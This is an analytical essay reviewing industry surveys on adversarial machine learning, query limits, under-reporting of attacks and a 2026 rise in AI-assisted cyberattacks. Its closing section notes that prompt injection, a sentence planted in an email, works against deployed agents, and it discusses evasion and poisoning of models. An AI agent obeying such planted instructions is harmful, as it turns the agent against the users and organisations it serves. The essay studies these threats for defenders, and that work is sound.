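For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, most of them in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems. One security analyst said that attacks on models looked "futuristic" and was more worried about malware and targeted phishing emails.

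When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning and only two chose evasion. Raff and colleagues, by contrast, consider evasion realistic and poisoning unrealistic. Siva Kumar's interviews measured what organisations feared, though, and he and his colleagues suspect that Tay's notoriety had made poisoning memorable.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Some reported evasion and poisoning, so such attacks do happen outside laboratories, but the researchers conclude that these attacks are less common than ordinary security incidents. Practitioners who considered an attack irrelevant often said that the way they had deployed the model made it infeasible. This supports the idea that a system's design can protect its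 model, although the practitioners were judging their own designs.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a later survey of 271 practitioners on what outsiders could access. Only 4.1% described a system open to white-box evasion, while 34.6% described one open to black-box evasion. A quarter gave outsiders no access to the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs.

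The survey also compared the number of queries that outsiders can send with the number that published black-box attacks need. About 19% of the practitioners didn't answer this question.

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | n/a |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
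| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | n/a |

Most published attacks need more queries than a strict owner allows, but all of them are possible against the 15.6% of systems with no query limit. The owners of those systems could add one fairly easily.

The 4.1% figure could understate the share of users threatened by white-box attacks. The survey counts a small firm's internal model and a model built into a popular browser as one answer each, but attackers have far more to gain from the browser.

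The newest and smallest survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), questioned 12 professionals and 15 students. Five of the professionals had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects, which attackers may not have exploited. The students tried two training exercises and answered different questions from the professionals, so the study can't really compare industry's view of the threat with academia's.

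### Attacks that nobody notices or reports

If $T$ attacks take place, defenders notice a share $d$ of them, and victims publish a share $r$ of those they notice, the number of published cases is

$$N = T \times d \times r$$

Suppose defenders notice 10% of evasion attacks and publish 5% of those. Each published case then stands for 200 attacks. Victims of ransomware nearly always notice, because the attacker asks them for money. If they also publish 5% of cases, each one stands for about 20 attacks. Equal numbers of published cases would mean roughly ten times as many evasion attacks as ransomware attacks. These percentages are invented, but the difference in the detection rate $d$ is surely real, because a successful evasion attack looks like an ordinary mistake or leaves no visible sign.

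Asking defenders for $d$ doesn't work very well. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked how likely people were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers spread widely around 50, as they might if people were guessing, and the researchers didn't use them.

Incident collections also probably contain too many demonstrations and too few crimes, because researchers who break a product want people to know, while victims may prefer to keep quiet.

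Surveys are also biased by who takes part. Only 29% of the practitioners in the 2022 survey said they knew about attacks on machine learning. Nine others declined to take part because they knew too little, hadn't met the problem or thought it irrelevant, and one declined because of confidentiality. But the researchers recruited partly through an online community for a toolkit that tests models against attacks, and its members probably know more about such attacks than most practitioners. These biases are in different directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

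People who knew more about attacks on models were more worried about them. Kakkad and colleagues likewise report that concern was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. However, they tested six such associations on 12 people, and only one, which concerns privacy, remains statistically significant after the standard correction for multiple tests. Even if the pattern is real, it could mean that untrained people overlook attacks or that training makes people worry too much.

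### Does the claim survive cheaper attacks?

Cyberattacks have become cheaper since these surveys. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to better ones, with software that security teams had designed to test their own networks. The resulting agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and learn at once from their failures.

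This is a rise in attacks that *use* AI, which are easy to confuse with attacks *on* a model:

| | Attacker uses AI or machine learning | Attacker doesn't need it |
|---|---|---|
| Target is ordinary software or people | Agents that search networks for forgotten keys | Traditional phishing and malware |
| Target is a model | A substitute model trained to fool a mail filter | Decades-old tricks on a phishing page, or instructions planted in an email |

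The NCSC's account belongs in the top left of the table. The agency said "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the agency's chief executive had made the same point three weeks earlier. So far this fits the view that attackers prefer ordinary weaknesses.

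Models may not remain rare targets, because an attacker picks the cheapest route. Suppose that breaking in through a neglected server costs $500 and evading a fraud model costs $5,000. If AI makes both ten times cheaper, the server is still the cheaper target, at $50 against $500. But if the owner follows the NCSC's advice and secures the server, and the next ordinary route costs $1,000 even with AI, the fraud model becomes the cheapest target. Raff and colleagues predicted this shift, and cheap attacks on ordinary software could bring it forward by forcing companies to fix their other weaknesses.

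AI also reduces the engineering cost that has kept criminals from attacking models. In a tweet that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that building a tool to produce many different evasion attacks with no obvious feature in common costs more than calculating an attack. Agents that write software can now do much of that engineering.

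Cheap automated labour weakens some design changes more than others. A gate that works by being tedious to get past will lose much of its value against an agent. But an agent can't make a sixth attempt on an account that locks after five, and it can't collect a key in person. The NCSC also found that current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, which helps owners who monitor queries, though it warned that future tools may be stealthier.

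The claim that attackers rarely target the model is harder to defend for prompt injection, which may take only a sentence in an email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes eleven attacks on real products, which show that prompt injection works on agents in use, but not how often criminals try it.

The surveys can't fill this gap. Grosse and colleagues did not send their 2023 questionnaire to people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and Kakkad and colleagues recruited some of their 12 professionals at a 2023 conference, before agents that read email and use tools were common. The reassuring figures about attackers' habits therefore come mostly from classifiers, which are much harder to manipulate with a sentence than such agents are.
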